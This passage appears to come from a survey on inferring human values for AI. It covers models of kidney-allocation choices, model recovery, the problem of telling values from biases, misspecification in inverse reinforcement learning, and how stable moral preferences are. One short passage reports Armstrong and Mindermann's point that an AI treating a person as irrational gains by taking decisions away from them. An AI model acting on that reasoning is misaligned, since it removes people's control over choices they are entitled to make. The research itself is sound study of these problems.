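Cousins and colleagues tried to get closer to the decision process by restricting the kind of model they fit. As the first section described, their model edits each feature separately and then combines the results. They derive this structure from a set of axioms, which in plain words are:

- Swapping the order of two patients does not change who is more likely to receive the kidney.
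- The probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C.
- For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, some other patient exists against whom the first would win with that probability. This is a technical condition.
- The effect of changing two features at once follows from the effects of changing each one alone. A weaker version makes an exception for chosen context features, so that life-years might count only when a patient has no dependents.

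The first three axioms imply that each patient has a score and that the choice depends on the difference between the scores. Adding the fourth makes the score a sum of separately edited features:

P(A over B) = σ(Σ [hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ)])

Here hᵢ is the editing rule for feature i, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the total into a probability. If every editing rule multiplies its feature by a weight and the curve is logistic, the two-stage model becomes the weighted Bradley-Terry model. The two-stage model can therefore fit anything the weighted model fits, and it can also fit thresholds.

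The group tested it on kidney decisions from an earlier study of how stable people's answers are, which five of the group's six members had co-written. Study One had 15 participants with about 383 usable answers each, and Study Two had 40 with about 330. Patients in Study One differed in dependents, decades of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day and crimes committed. Those in Study Two differed in elderly dependents, life-years gained, years of waiting, working hours and obesity. For each participant, the researchers fitted every model to a random 70% of the answers and tested it on the other 30%.

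They also created five artificial decision-makers who followed known heuristics, with 1,000 choices each. The average accuracies were:

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Artificial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, with a logistic curve | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Support-vector machine | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Drift-diffusion | 0.89 | 0.88 | not run |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
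| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Bradley-Terry with neural scores | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The logistic model is the plain weighted Bradley-Terry model. The paper uses the name Bradley-Terry for a version that calculates the scores with a small neural network, and that version did much worse in Study Two. A support-vector machine finds the boundary that best separates choices of one patient from choices of the other. The drift-diffusion model predicted choices about as well as the logistic model, as expected, since its drift was a weighted sum of features.

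### Does it match how people decide?

The best evidence for the two-stage model comes from an artificial decision-maker called DM1. DM1 gives one point to the patient who would gain more life-years, one to any patient with dependents and one to any patient who has waited more than six years. It then adds random noise to the difference in points and picks the patient who comes out ahead. The two-stage model predicted 76% of DM1's choices, the logistic model 74% and the decision tree 68%.

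The models' accuracies differ by only two points, but what they learned differs a lot. The two-stage model's editing rules jumped between no dependents and some, and again at about six years of waiting. The logistic model fitted straight lines to both dependents and waiting time. Noise in DM1's choices limits how far apart the accuracies can be. When two patients are one point apart, DM1 picks the one with fewer points 16% of the time. If half of all patients have dependents, half have waited more than six years, and no two patients would gain the same number of life-years, even the exact rule would predict only about 80% of the choices.

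So the model can find thresholds that exist. But all five artificial decision-makers used heuristics, so the simulations do not show how often the model would find a threshold in someone who has none. Some curves will bend by chance when most features have three possible values and there are only a few hundred noisy answers.

The model also failed to improve on the others for DM5, which counts the features that favour each patient. The axioms suggest why. If the values for life-years, dependents and years of waiting are (3, 2, 1) for patient A, (2, 1, 3) for B and (1, 3, 2) for C, someone who counts features prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can produce this cycle, so the two-stage model cannot represent it, even though counting is one of the heuristics that motivated the work.

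The two-stage and logistic models had comparable accuracy for every real participant. For one participant, P4, the two-stage model predicted 78% of answers and the logistic model 76%, with a standard deviation of 4 or 5 points across the random splits. Each split had only about 115 test answers, so a two-point lead is two or three answers. Under the two-stage model, P4 appeared to care about life gained only when a patient had no dependents, and to treat one dependent as nearly equivalent to two. This description is plausible, but there is no known rule to compare it with.

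Accuracy is also poor at telling models apart because it only counts which option a model favours, not how strongly. In the example at the start of this section, the true rule and the weighted model differ by about one point in accuracy. But with 300 answers, the true rule's log-likelihood would be about 7 higher on average, which is considerable evidence in its favour. Comparing likelihoods might therefore separate the models better on the real answers too.

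Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that the model's explanations need testing with real users. They also say that the axioms describe an ideal version of a person's decision process, which actual choices may not follow. Their results show that a model can include the kinds of rules people report without losing accuracy, but not yet that the model's rules are the ones these 55 people were using.

### Testing whether the data can identify the right model

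Model recovery extends parameter recovery to whole models. The researcher simulates data from each candidate model, fits every candidate to each simulated dataset, and counts how often the comparison selects the model that produced the data. These counts form a table called a confusion matrix.

*Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs* (Scholten, Read and Sanborn, 2016) compares models of how people choose between payment plans, such as $1,000 in two years versus $500 in one year and another $500 in three. In the discounting model, a payment counts for less the later it comes. In the tradeoff model, people weigh the total against how long it takes to build up. A sequences model adds a liking or dislike for payments that improve over time or are evenly spread. It has two versions, which differ in whether people take account of years for which a plan lists no payment.

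The researchers simulated 1,000 participants from each model, each answering the same 26 questions as the real participants. Each row below shows which model won when the model on the left produced the data:

| Source of the data | Tradeoff wins | Discounting wins | Sequences (ignoring gaps) wins | Sequences (counting gaps) wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradeoff | 94% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Discounting | 12% | 80% | 6% | 2% |
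| Sequences (ignoring gaps) | 1% | 8% | 89% | 3% |
| Sequences (counting gaps) | 6% | 4% | 3% | 87% |

The comparison picked the right model more than 87% of the time. But a researcher with real data knows only which model won and wants to know whether it is the right one, which means reading down the columns. If all four kinds of participant are equally common, the tradeoff model is right in 83% of its wins. This is the lowest figure of the four, even though the model has the highest recovery rate, because it also wins for some participants who were really discounting.

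The gap can be much larger. In an example from *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, the comparison always picked a model of random responding when that model had produced the data. But when the comparison picked the random model, there was only a 54% chance that it had produced the data. Another model was picked for just 30% of the data it produced, but when it was picked, there was a 97% chance that it had produced the data.

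The same tutorial shows that models are easier to tell apart when choices are less noisy, so the simulated participants need to be as inconsistent as real ones. In the payment study, Scholten and colleagues drew the choice-consistency parameter evenly from 0 to 100, but the groups of real participants had typical values between about 0.3 and 4. The study's recovery rates are therefore probably too optimistic for real people.

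Good model recovery does not guarantee good parameter recovery. The researchers could usually tell which model best fit a participant but could not reliably estimate that participant's parameters, so they estimated parameters for whole groups.

### Fitting each model to the other's data

A confusion matrix shows how often a comparison goes wrong in general. The parametric bootstrap, which Wagenmakers and colleagues introduced in *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap* (2004), asks what a particular difference in fit means. For the weighted kidney model and a more flexible one that gives every feature value its own score, it works as follows:

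1. Choose parameter values for the weighted model and simulate a participant who answers the survey.
2. Fit both models to the simulated answers and record how much better the flexible one fits.
3. Repeat this many times to find the usual range of differences when the weighted model is true.
4. Do the same with data simulated from the flexible model.
5. Compare the difference found for the real participant with both ranges, and pick the model under which it is more likely.

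In the survey from the start of this section, each person gives 300 answers. If a participant weighs every dependent equally, the flexible model will still fit better, by about 1 unit of log-likelihood on average, because its two extra parameters fit noise. If the participant cares only whether there are any dependents (the threshold rule), the flexible model will fit better by about 8. If it fits a real participant better by 2, the bootstrap favours the weighted model, because a difference of 2 is roughly five times as likely under equal weighting as under the threshold rule. Choosing by fit alone would select the flexible model instead.

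The result of cross-fitting depends on the parameter values used in the simulations. One variant takes them from fits to resampled versions of the real data, and another draws them from ranges set in advance. Schultheis and Naidu (2014), in *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method*, compared the variants on three models of forgetting under 54 combinations of noise, sample size and other settings. The variant that used the data often did worse than picking the model with the better fit, while the variant with preset ranges consistently did better. However, the test drew the true parameter values from those same ranges, which gave the preset variant an advantage it may not have with real participants.

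Schultheis and Naidu also extended the method to three or more models. They score how well every candidate model fits each simulated dataset, then find the simulated datasets whose lists of scores are most similar to the real dataset's list. They select the model that generated most of these datasets.

### Choosing questions that separate the models

If simulations show that the candidate models are too similar on the planned questions, researchers can ask different ones. For example, each answer to the question about patients with five dependents and one dependent increases the true rule's log-likelihood advantage over the weighted model by about 0.82 on average, compared with 0.024 for a random question from the original survey. One answer to it therefore provides as much evidence, on average, as more than 30 answers to random survey questions.

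Scholten and colleagues chose most of their payment questions this way. They searched for pairs of plans in which standard discounting favoured one plan at any interest rate and the time taken to accumulate the money favoured the other. In a later experiment with 848 people, they used one set of questions to find which model best fit each participant, then tested a prediction on questions they had left out. The tradeoff model predicts that adding "and $0 in one year" to an offer of $100 today makes people more willing to wait for a larger payment, whereas adding "$0 today" to the later offer makes no difference. The participants whom the tradeoff model described best were the ones who showed this pattern. Correctly predicting answers to questions left out of the fitting is much stronger evidence for a model than a slightly better fit to the questions already used.

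Sometimes no choice question can distinguish two models. Suppose one person picks the patient with dependents and considers life-years only to break ties, while another adds up both features but gives dependents an overwhelming weight. They will make the same choices, but they need different information. *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically* (2009) describes experiments that hide each piece of information behind a card and record which cards people open. Someone who uses life-years only to break ties has no reason to open the life-years cards when just one patient has dependents.

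*Processing of recognition information and additional cues* (Glöckner and Bröder, 2011) used choices, confidence and response times together for a similar reason. In earlier studies, a simple rule that favours whatever a person recognises had accounted for a considerable share of choices. Some people might have been using the rule, or perhaps nobody was and another strategy happened to predict the same choices.

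### The best model may still be a poor one

As with the penalties for flexibility, the model that wins one of these comparisons may still be a poor one. A confusion matrix will not reveal this, because every simulated participant follows one of the candidate models.

Including a model of random choice is a simple safeguard against crediting people with preferences that their answers barely support. When Scholten and colleagues added one, it came second overall. Of the 312 participants whom the tradeoff model had described best, 100 were now better described as choosing at random, apart from sometimes noticing when one plan was clearly better. The same was true of 70% of those whom the sequences model that ignores gaps had described best.

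The researchers also checked each model's absolute fit by simulating choices from it and testing whether these differed from its predictions as much as the real choices did. The tradeoff model passed for all the participants it described best. But so did the random model with its adjustment for clearly better plans, which suggests the check was not very demanding. A model that predicts noisy answers can pass easily because almost any answers are noisy enough to fit it.

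### When mimicry is harmless

A developer who wants to predict choices could reasonably reply that they don't need to know how people make them. Scholten and colleagues say they don't expect people to perform the calculations in their formula, which is only meant to capture what people are sensitive to. Cousins and colleagues accept that accurate prediction may be enough for something like an online recommender system. If two models make the same predictions, choosing the wrong one doesn't change what a system does. If a hospital used the models from the start of this section only to predict this participant's answers about patients with up to two dependents, their predictions would differ in two of 36 cases, and the participant has only a weak preference in those.

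This defence covers the predictions the models agree on, and a developer can identify these before using either model. It fails for the patient with five dependents, where one model predicts the opposite of what the participant would choose. It also fails when a system uses more than the predicted choice. A program that adds up scores would treat each additional dependent as a further reason to give a patient the kidney, but the participant gives no weight to dependents after the first.

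Running several models side by side can flag such cases for a person to decide. But the models may agree and all be wrong. Cousins and colleagues required every editing rule to move in a single direction, and a plain weighted model has the same restriction. If a participant favoured patients with one or two dependents over patients with none or with five, both kinds of model would miss that preference, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

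## Separating what people value from how they err

The models in the previous section disagreed about at least some choices, so a well-chosen question could usually separate them. But two models of a person can agree about every choice and still lead an AI to act differently, when one treats a pattern in the choices as something the person values and the other treats it as a mistake.

Value learning therefore has to infer both a person's values and the process that turns those values into choices. Researchers usually write the values as a reward function, which gives each outcome a score, and call the process a planner. If someone drives to a closed shop, we conclude that they wanted groceries and had the opening hours wrong, not that they like closed shops. That conclusion assumes a planner that allows for false beliefs. Ho and Griffiths distinguish forward models, which predict choices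 from goals, from inverse models, which infer goals from choices. An inverse model can include a forward model, and errors in the forward model can then cause errors in the inferred goals.

### One pattern of choices, two explanations

People often judge a harmful act worse than an equally harmful omission. Take an invented member of a hospital committee who decides whether to switch a ward to a new drug. Switching will cause severe reactions in *a* patients who would otherwise have been fine. Not switching will leave *o* other patients with equally severe reactions. In this member's choices, a reaction caused by switching counts twice as much as one the committee allows:

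P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(o − 2a)))

The member switches 50% of the time if causing one reaction would prevent two, and 27% of the time if causing two would prevent three.

We can treat the factor of two as part of what the person values. The reward is then −2a for switching and −o for not switching, and the planner favors the higher-scoring option with a choice consistency of 1. The person believes that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and acts on that belief with some noise.

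We can also write it as a bias. The reward is now −a for switching and −o for not switching, so every reaction counts equally. But the planner doubles any harm caused by acting before comparing the options. This person wants as few reactions as possible but is reluctant to act, perhaps out of fear of blame.

Both versions give the formula above for every *a* and *o*, so their likelihood, held-out accuracy and simulated behaviour are identical. More dilemmas of this kind therefore can't tell them apart, whereas new kinds of offer could separate the rival values of κ in the harm-aversion experiment described earlier.

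The difference appears when an AI takes over the decision, because it maximises the reward without making the planner's errors. If switching would harm two patients and not switching would harm three, an AI trained on the first version compares −4 with −3 and does not switch, while an AI trained on the second compares −2 with −3 and switches. They disagree whenever *o* is between *a* and 2*a*. Across 100 such wards, the first AI allows 300 reactions and the second causes 200. The second AI has violated the member's values 100 times if the reluctance to switch was a value, but if it was a bias, the first AI has let 100 more patients suffer than the member wanted.

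A forum post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares such cases with two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data will ever change the relative probability of the two theories, but in practice either one can be used to make predictions. The choice matters more for values, because an AI uses them to decide what to do.

Most of the models described so far use the first version by default. A weighted kidney model or a Bradley-Terry reward model treats every systematic pattern in people's choices as a value and only random inconsistency as error.

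### Why more behaviour does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. Even if an AI already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, that behaviour is compatible with every reward function, because we can pair any reward function with a planner that ignores it and still produces the behaviour.

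The proof treats behaviour as a rule without randomness, so the table below uses only the committee member's more frequent answer. All five rows predict that answer in every dilemma. The first two are the versions above, and the other three follow the paper's constructions.

| What the person values | How the person chooses | What an AI with these values does (2 harmed or 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Less harm, with harm from acts counting double | Picks the best option | Does not switch |
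| Less harm, with all harm counting equally | Doubles harm from acts, then picks the best option | Switches |
| Doing exactly what this person does | Picks the best option | Does not switch |
| More harm, with harm from acts counting double | Picks the worst option | Switches |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule, whatever the reward | Has no reason to prefer either |

The fourth row reverses both the reward and the planner from the first row by adding a minus sign to each, so the planner now picks the option with the lowest score. The two reversals cancel out, leaving the person's behaviour unchanged, but an AI that maximised the reversed reward would try to harm as many patients as it could.

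An AI with no assumptions about the planner therefore can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the reward an AI loses by not acting in the best way. Whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function compatible with the human's behaviour.

The choice of explanation also affects how much control an AI leaves to people. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI serving an irrational person can gain by taking decisions away from them. An AI that treats the committee member's reluctance as a bias has a reason to keep the member from deciding about wards, while one that treats it as a value would gain only by removing the noise from the member's answers.

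### Why preferring simpler explanations does not help

The last three rows of the table look contrived, and scientists normally reject contrived explanations in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. The argument has three steps:

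1. Any program that produces a planner and a reward needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce the person's behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. The third and fifth rows add only a few instructions to that program. One rewards whatever the program outputs, and the other outputs it regardless of the reward. They are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.
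3. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few more instructions, so the fourth row is about as simple as the first.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic explanation is probably longer than the contrived ones, because it has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these people's values would have to include the size of that difference and the reason for it. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a program's length depends on the programming language, and that someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. Their result covers languages that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in a few symbols.

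Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't distinguish the first two rows either. Each has to include the factor of two once, and it takes about as much space to describe in the planner as in the reward.

People often agree when they interpret each other's behaviour, so they must be using assumptions that they did not get from behaviour alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Hardly anyone would object to the assumption that people generally prefer less suffering, and it is enough to reject the fourth and fifth rows. But choosing between the first two rows requires an assumption about whether causing harm is worse than allowing it, and thoughtful people disagree about that.

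Looking inside the decision process might help separate values from errors. In an example from the paper, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These two explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions. Seeing whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner would show which is right, but we would need to know what each part of her reasoning represents. Even if a brain scan found the committee member's factor of two, we would still have to decide whether that part of the brain was valuing outcomes or distorting them.

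### What a wrong planner does to the inferred values

In practice, researchers assume a planner and accept that it is not quite right. The mismatch between a model's assumed form and the process that produced the data is called misspecification. Researchers have studied its effects most in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's actions over a series of decisions. Researchers there usually assume Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with the total reward it leads to. For a single choice between two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model with a choice-consistency parameter.

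Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mismatches are harmless. They imagine an algorithm that assumes a person uses one planner when the person actually uses another. Given unlimited data from that person, the algorithm finds a reward function that reproduces the data under the assumed planner. The mismatch is harmless if this reward function is always equivalent to the true one. Two reward functions can count as equivalent if they recommend the same best actions or, more strictly, if they rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines robustness to these mismatches in the same way for any data that depend on the true reward, which would include survey answers.

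| Assumed planner | Same best actions | Same full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | No mismatch is harmless | Not guaranteed even without a mismatch |
| Boltzmann rational | Harmless if the person takes the best actions most often | Harmless only if choice consistency alone is wrong |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | No simple condition | Harmless only if the weight on randomness alone is wrong |

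The committee member illustrates the middle row. If the reluctance to act is a bias, switching is the best action whenever it prevents more reactions than it causes. But when causing two reactions would prevent three, the member switches only 27% of the time. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that the member prefers not to switch. If the member's only fault were inconsistency, and the switching rate were 55% instead of 73%, the algorithm would still identify the right action.

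These results count an inferred reward as a failure unless it is equivalent to the true one, however small the error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measured the distance between reward functions, from 0 when two functions rank all behaviour identically to 1 when they rank it in opposite order. They proved that for any planner that responds smoothly to the reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can correspond to a distance arbitrarily close to 1.

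If a person chooses an option 50.1% of the time, its inferred score is slightly higher than the alternative's. At 49.9%, the ranking reverses. The reversal hardly matters if the person cares little about the choice. But someone who has strong values and chooses very inconsistently would produce the same percentages, and for that person the reversal could matter a great deal.

They also found that even a small error in the discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one, removes any guarantee of a distance below 0.5. The reason is that behaviour never determines a reward function completely. We can add a bonus Φ for entering a state and take it away again on leaving:

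new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

With the correct discount factor γ, these additions cancel over time and don't affect which behaviour is best, so the algorithm may infer a reward that contains them. If the true factor is 0.95 and the assumed one is 0.94, every step leaves a remainder of 0.01 × Φ. The behaviour doesn't limit the size of Φ, so the remainder can outweigh everything the person cares about.

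Single dilemmas involve no such series of decisions, so this result is less worrying for surveys than for systems that infer values from how people live. Skalse and Abate add that restricting the reward functions an algorithm may consider can sometimes remove the problem, provided the true one is still among them.

Simulations suggest that the damage also occurs outside worst cases. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and had an algorithm infer their rewards, either with the right model of the bias or by assuming Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the differences between biases. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because a better one was too far away to notice. Assuming Boltzmann rationality, the algorithm inferred that the nearby reward was nearly as good as the distant one.

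### When the error stays bounded

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they also began with a worst case. They considered tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to turn a wheel. For any dataset and any assumed planner, they constructed a nearly identical true planner that makes the inferred reward so wrong that its squared error exceeds half the largest possible.

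In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1 and values numbers near 0. The person behaves as the algorithm assumes, except that he or she greatly overvalues a tiny interval around one number. If that number is 1 and the data contain no other choice, the algorithm infers that the person values numbers near 1. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias would have to affect exactly the actions in the data.

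Their positive result is a bound on the average error:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ* is the true set of reward parameters, θ̃ is the inferred set, and D measures how much the true and assumed planners' choice probabilities differ (their Kullback–Leibler divergence). D is calculated at the true reward and averaged over the situations the person encounters. The bound has two conditions:

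- The true planner and the data single out one set of reward parameters.
- Both planners are strongly log-concave. As the reward parameters change, the log-probability of any action follows a curve with a single peak, and *c* is the least amount by which the curve bends.

Roughly, the second condition is that once increasing a reward has made an action less attractive, increasing it further cannot make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition, in which going up is best when a reward is low or high but not in between. Taken literally, the kidney model violates it too, because a single comparison between two patients leaves some combinations of the three weights undetermined. But the proof needs the condition to hold only on average across the data, which a varied survey could satisfy.

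In dilemmas where causing one reaction would prevent two, an unbiased person who gives every reaction a weight of 1 would switch 73% of the time. If a bias inflates the weight on caused reactions by 10%, the person switches 71% of the time, and an algorithm that assumes no bias infers a weight of 1.1. If the bias doubles the weight, the person switches 50% of the time and the algorithm infers a weight of 2. The estimate of the person's values is therefore more accurate when the model of the person is more accurate, as the bound implies.

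However, a developer can't calculate D from choices, because D compares the planners at the true reward, which is unknown. The choices don't determine that reward, since the inferred weights of 1.1 and 2 both fit them perfectly. The bound shows that understanding human error better would help, but it doesn't show how to recognise an error.

Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in simulations and with 10 people who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then inferred the location of the landing pad using assumed planners that ranged from near-perfect play to this imitation. The inferred location was more accurate when the assumed planner was closer to human play. This is encouraging, but only one number in the reward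 had to be inferred, and the researchers already knew its true value.

Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases more than one reward function ties for the best fit to the data, and that nobody has established how often strong log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two reward functions can have nearly the same parameters and rank everything in opposite order. These are fair criticisms of the bound as a guarantee. But their own results mostly concern what could go wrong for some reward function, so those results don't show that a typical mistake about people leads to a large error.

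### Learning people's errors from known rewards

If we knew what people wanted in some tasks, we could learn how they err there and correct for those errors in other tasks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on simulated people moving around a grid. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them, and some gave in to nearby temptations.

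Shah and colleagues first train a neural network to act as the planner, using tasks with known rewards. They then hold the network fixed and search for the rewards that would make it reproduce the person's behaviour in new tasks. This requires that people plan the same way in both sets of tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption because people probably have different biases in different tasks.

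A second version assumes that people are close to optimal and needs no known rewards. This assumption rules out the reversed reward in the table above, but it also favours treating the committee member's reluctance as a value, because the member is then optimal apart from noise.

Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the lost accuracy outweighed the method's gains. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems would need to combine data with what psychologists already know about biases.

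A newer method, described in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), avoids that drawback by not modelling the planner. It trains one network to summarise a person's behaviour and another to predict the reward of any situation from that summary, using examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions and with enough data, the method does as well as any method could with the same kind of behaviour. The method came close to the maximum possible score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark and also worked on simulated robot tasks, even when the demonstrations were very poor. The neural-network problem therefore looks largely solved, but the method still needs known rewards, and people must behave the same way in training and in use.

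### Do known rewards exist for moral choices?

For some moral choices, developers nearly know the true reward. If the committee member has to cause either one reaction or five, a developer can safely assume that the member wants to cause one. An algorithm could learn from such cases that people prefer less harm, and how often they err. But it couldn't learn whether the reluctance to act is a bias, because both options are acts. Choices between two omissions have the same limitation. Only a dilemma between an act and an omission bears on the factor of two, and in those dilemmas the true reward is what's in dispute.

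A developer could label those dilemmas anyway. If the developer assigned rewards of −a and −o, the algorithm would learn to treat the reluctance as a bias, whereas with −2a and −o it would learn to treat it as a value. Supervised Reward Inference could learn either set of labels equally well, and its accuracy on held-out cases would be just as high with either set, because the same developer would have labelled those cases too.

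Researchers can also create a known reward by paying participants to minimise the total number of reactions in a simulated ward. If participants still switched too rarely, this would suggest some of the reluctance is an error, since it costs them money and no real patient is at risk. If they switched whenever it reduced the total, the reluctance in their own moral choices would look more like a value. This is probably the most informative test available, but it relies on Shah and colleagues' assumption that people plan the same way in both tasks, which could fail if people hesitate over real patients for reasons that don't arise in a game.

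Researchers could also ask people directly what they value, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's assessments of their own values can change with details as trivial as question order. Observers don't provide a neutral standard either. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. It still matters whether people endorse a pattern in their choices after reflection, but their answer is another judgment rather than a known reward.

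### People who are still learning

Some errors disappear with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning which actions are best. The learner sees the reward of each action, while the observer sees only the actions.

In one version, the learner's average loss per decision, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then do well by guessing that the learner's latest action is the best. In the simplest setting, the total loss from acting on these guesses is at most the learner's total loss plus one. But no method can reliably recover how good the other actions are. A person who settles on the best option reveals little about whether the next best is terrible or almost as good. An AI would need to know this if the best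 option became unavailable.

In the other version, the learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of the rewards that become more accurate over time. The observer can then recover the rewards from how often the learner takes each action, provided it knows the choice consistency and the sum of all the rewards. Other guarantees for this version remain conjectures.

Both versions assume that the true reward is fixed and that the learner observes it. A new committee member might refuse nearly every switch in January and, by December, accept any switch that reduces the number of reactions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' model would treat the January refusals as a beginner's mistakes, but the member may have changed values or given in to colleagues. The member also wouldn't observe the true reward, because hospital records would show how many patients had reactions but not how wrong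 it was to cause them.

### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

Researchers can also try to make people's choices fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked participants which of two short paths a delivery vehicle should take. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind most reward models.) The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination.

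Most reward learning assumes that people prefer the path with the higher total reward so far. A rival model assumes that they prefer the path with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions were closer to the best possible ones. The two models can predict different preferences. For example, a vehicle that collects a coin while driving the wrong way may have a higher total reward than one that is heading straight for the destination but has not arrived, even though the first vehicle's decisions were worse.

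In the first experiment, 39 participants saw each path's total, 43 saw its regret and 42, the control group, saw neither. Each judged 35 to 50 pairs. Participants who saw either number gave answers that fit the corresponding model significantly better than the control group's answers did (p < 0.01). In practice, developers could not show people these numbers, because calculating them requires already knowing the reward.

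The second experiment therefore taught participants to work out the total or the regret themselves. Each of the three groups, including a control group, had 10 participants, who each judged 50 pairs. Both kinds of training again improved the fit (p < 0.01). The learned reward functions improved with training in regret but not with training in totals, so answers that fit a model better don't always produce a better reward function.

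The training carried over only partly to a new game with a spaceship and different rewards. People trained to use totals still fit their model better than the control group (p < 0.01), but people trained to use regret did not. The regret group also reported more trouble focusing and following the method, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that these participants were tired.

This approach aims to change how people express their values without changing the values. In the delivery game, the researchers could check the result because they had taught everyone the reward and could compare it with what the algorithm learned. A hospital could similarly train its committee to count every reaction equally, and the answers would then fit a model without the factor of two. But after this training, a member who had always seen the reluctance as a weakness would give the same answers as one who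 held it as a principle. An AI trained on those answers would switch the ward on behalf of both.

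## Whether people's moral answers are stable enough to model

A committee member might refuse on Monday to switch a ward to a new drug, then agree to it on Thursday. Most surveys of moral choice ask each question only once, so they can't detect such changes, and a model fitted to Monday's answers could represent a passing mood as a lasting value. Researchers on two projects have therefore asked the same people, over several sessions, the same questions about who should get a kidney. Others have kept the dilemma the same and changed how they ask about it.

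### The same kidney questions over two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. (Cousins and colleagues later fitted their two-stage model to these answers.) Each session had about 60 questions. Six of them appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice per session in Study Two. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions to make the repeats harder to notice. They analysed only participants who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 of 30 in Study One and 52 of 82 in Study Two.

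The researchers measured response stability, the percentage of times a person gives their more frequent answer to a repeated question. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable, and nobody can score below 50%. The researchers designed three of the repeated questions to be easy and three to divide people. In Study Two, average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% on the easy questions and between 85.8% and 87.9% on the disputed ones. In one disputed question, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. Participants chose patient A 52.9% of the time. Only one question in Study One really divided people, and its stability was 89.7%.

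Stability varied widely between people around these averages. On each disputed question in Study Two, between 15 and 23 participants never changed their answer, while three or four had a stability below 60%. Those few may have had no preference at all. Random answers to twenty presentations of a question will usually include more of one option than the other, so their stability averages about 59%.

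The best predictor of these changes was how close the two patients' scores were in a weighted model of that participant's choices. On the disputed questions, the correlation between the score difference and stability was 0.43. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, because on the question above participants took an average of 13.7 seconds to give their less usual answer and 9.1 seconds to give their usual one. The number of features to compare doesn't explain them either, because the patients in one of the easy questions differed in all five features, just like those in the disputed ones.

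### The highest accuracy a model could reach

Suppose a participant picks patient A 86% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others. A model that always predicts A will be right 86% of the time, and no other fixed prediction can do better. This is the noise ceiling for that person and that question. Two of the person's own answers agree when both are A or both are B:

P(two answers agree) = 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76

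A good model can therefore predict this person's next answer more accurately than their previous answer does. Among the actual participants, two answers from the same person would agree slightly more often, about 80% of the time on average, because some participants never changed their minds.

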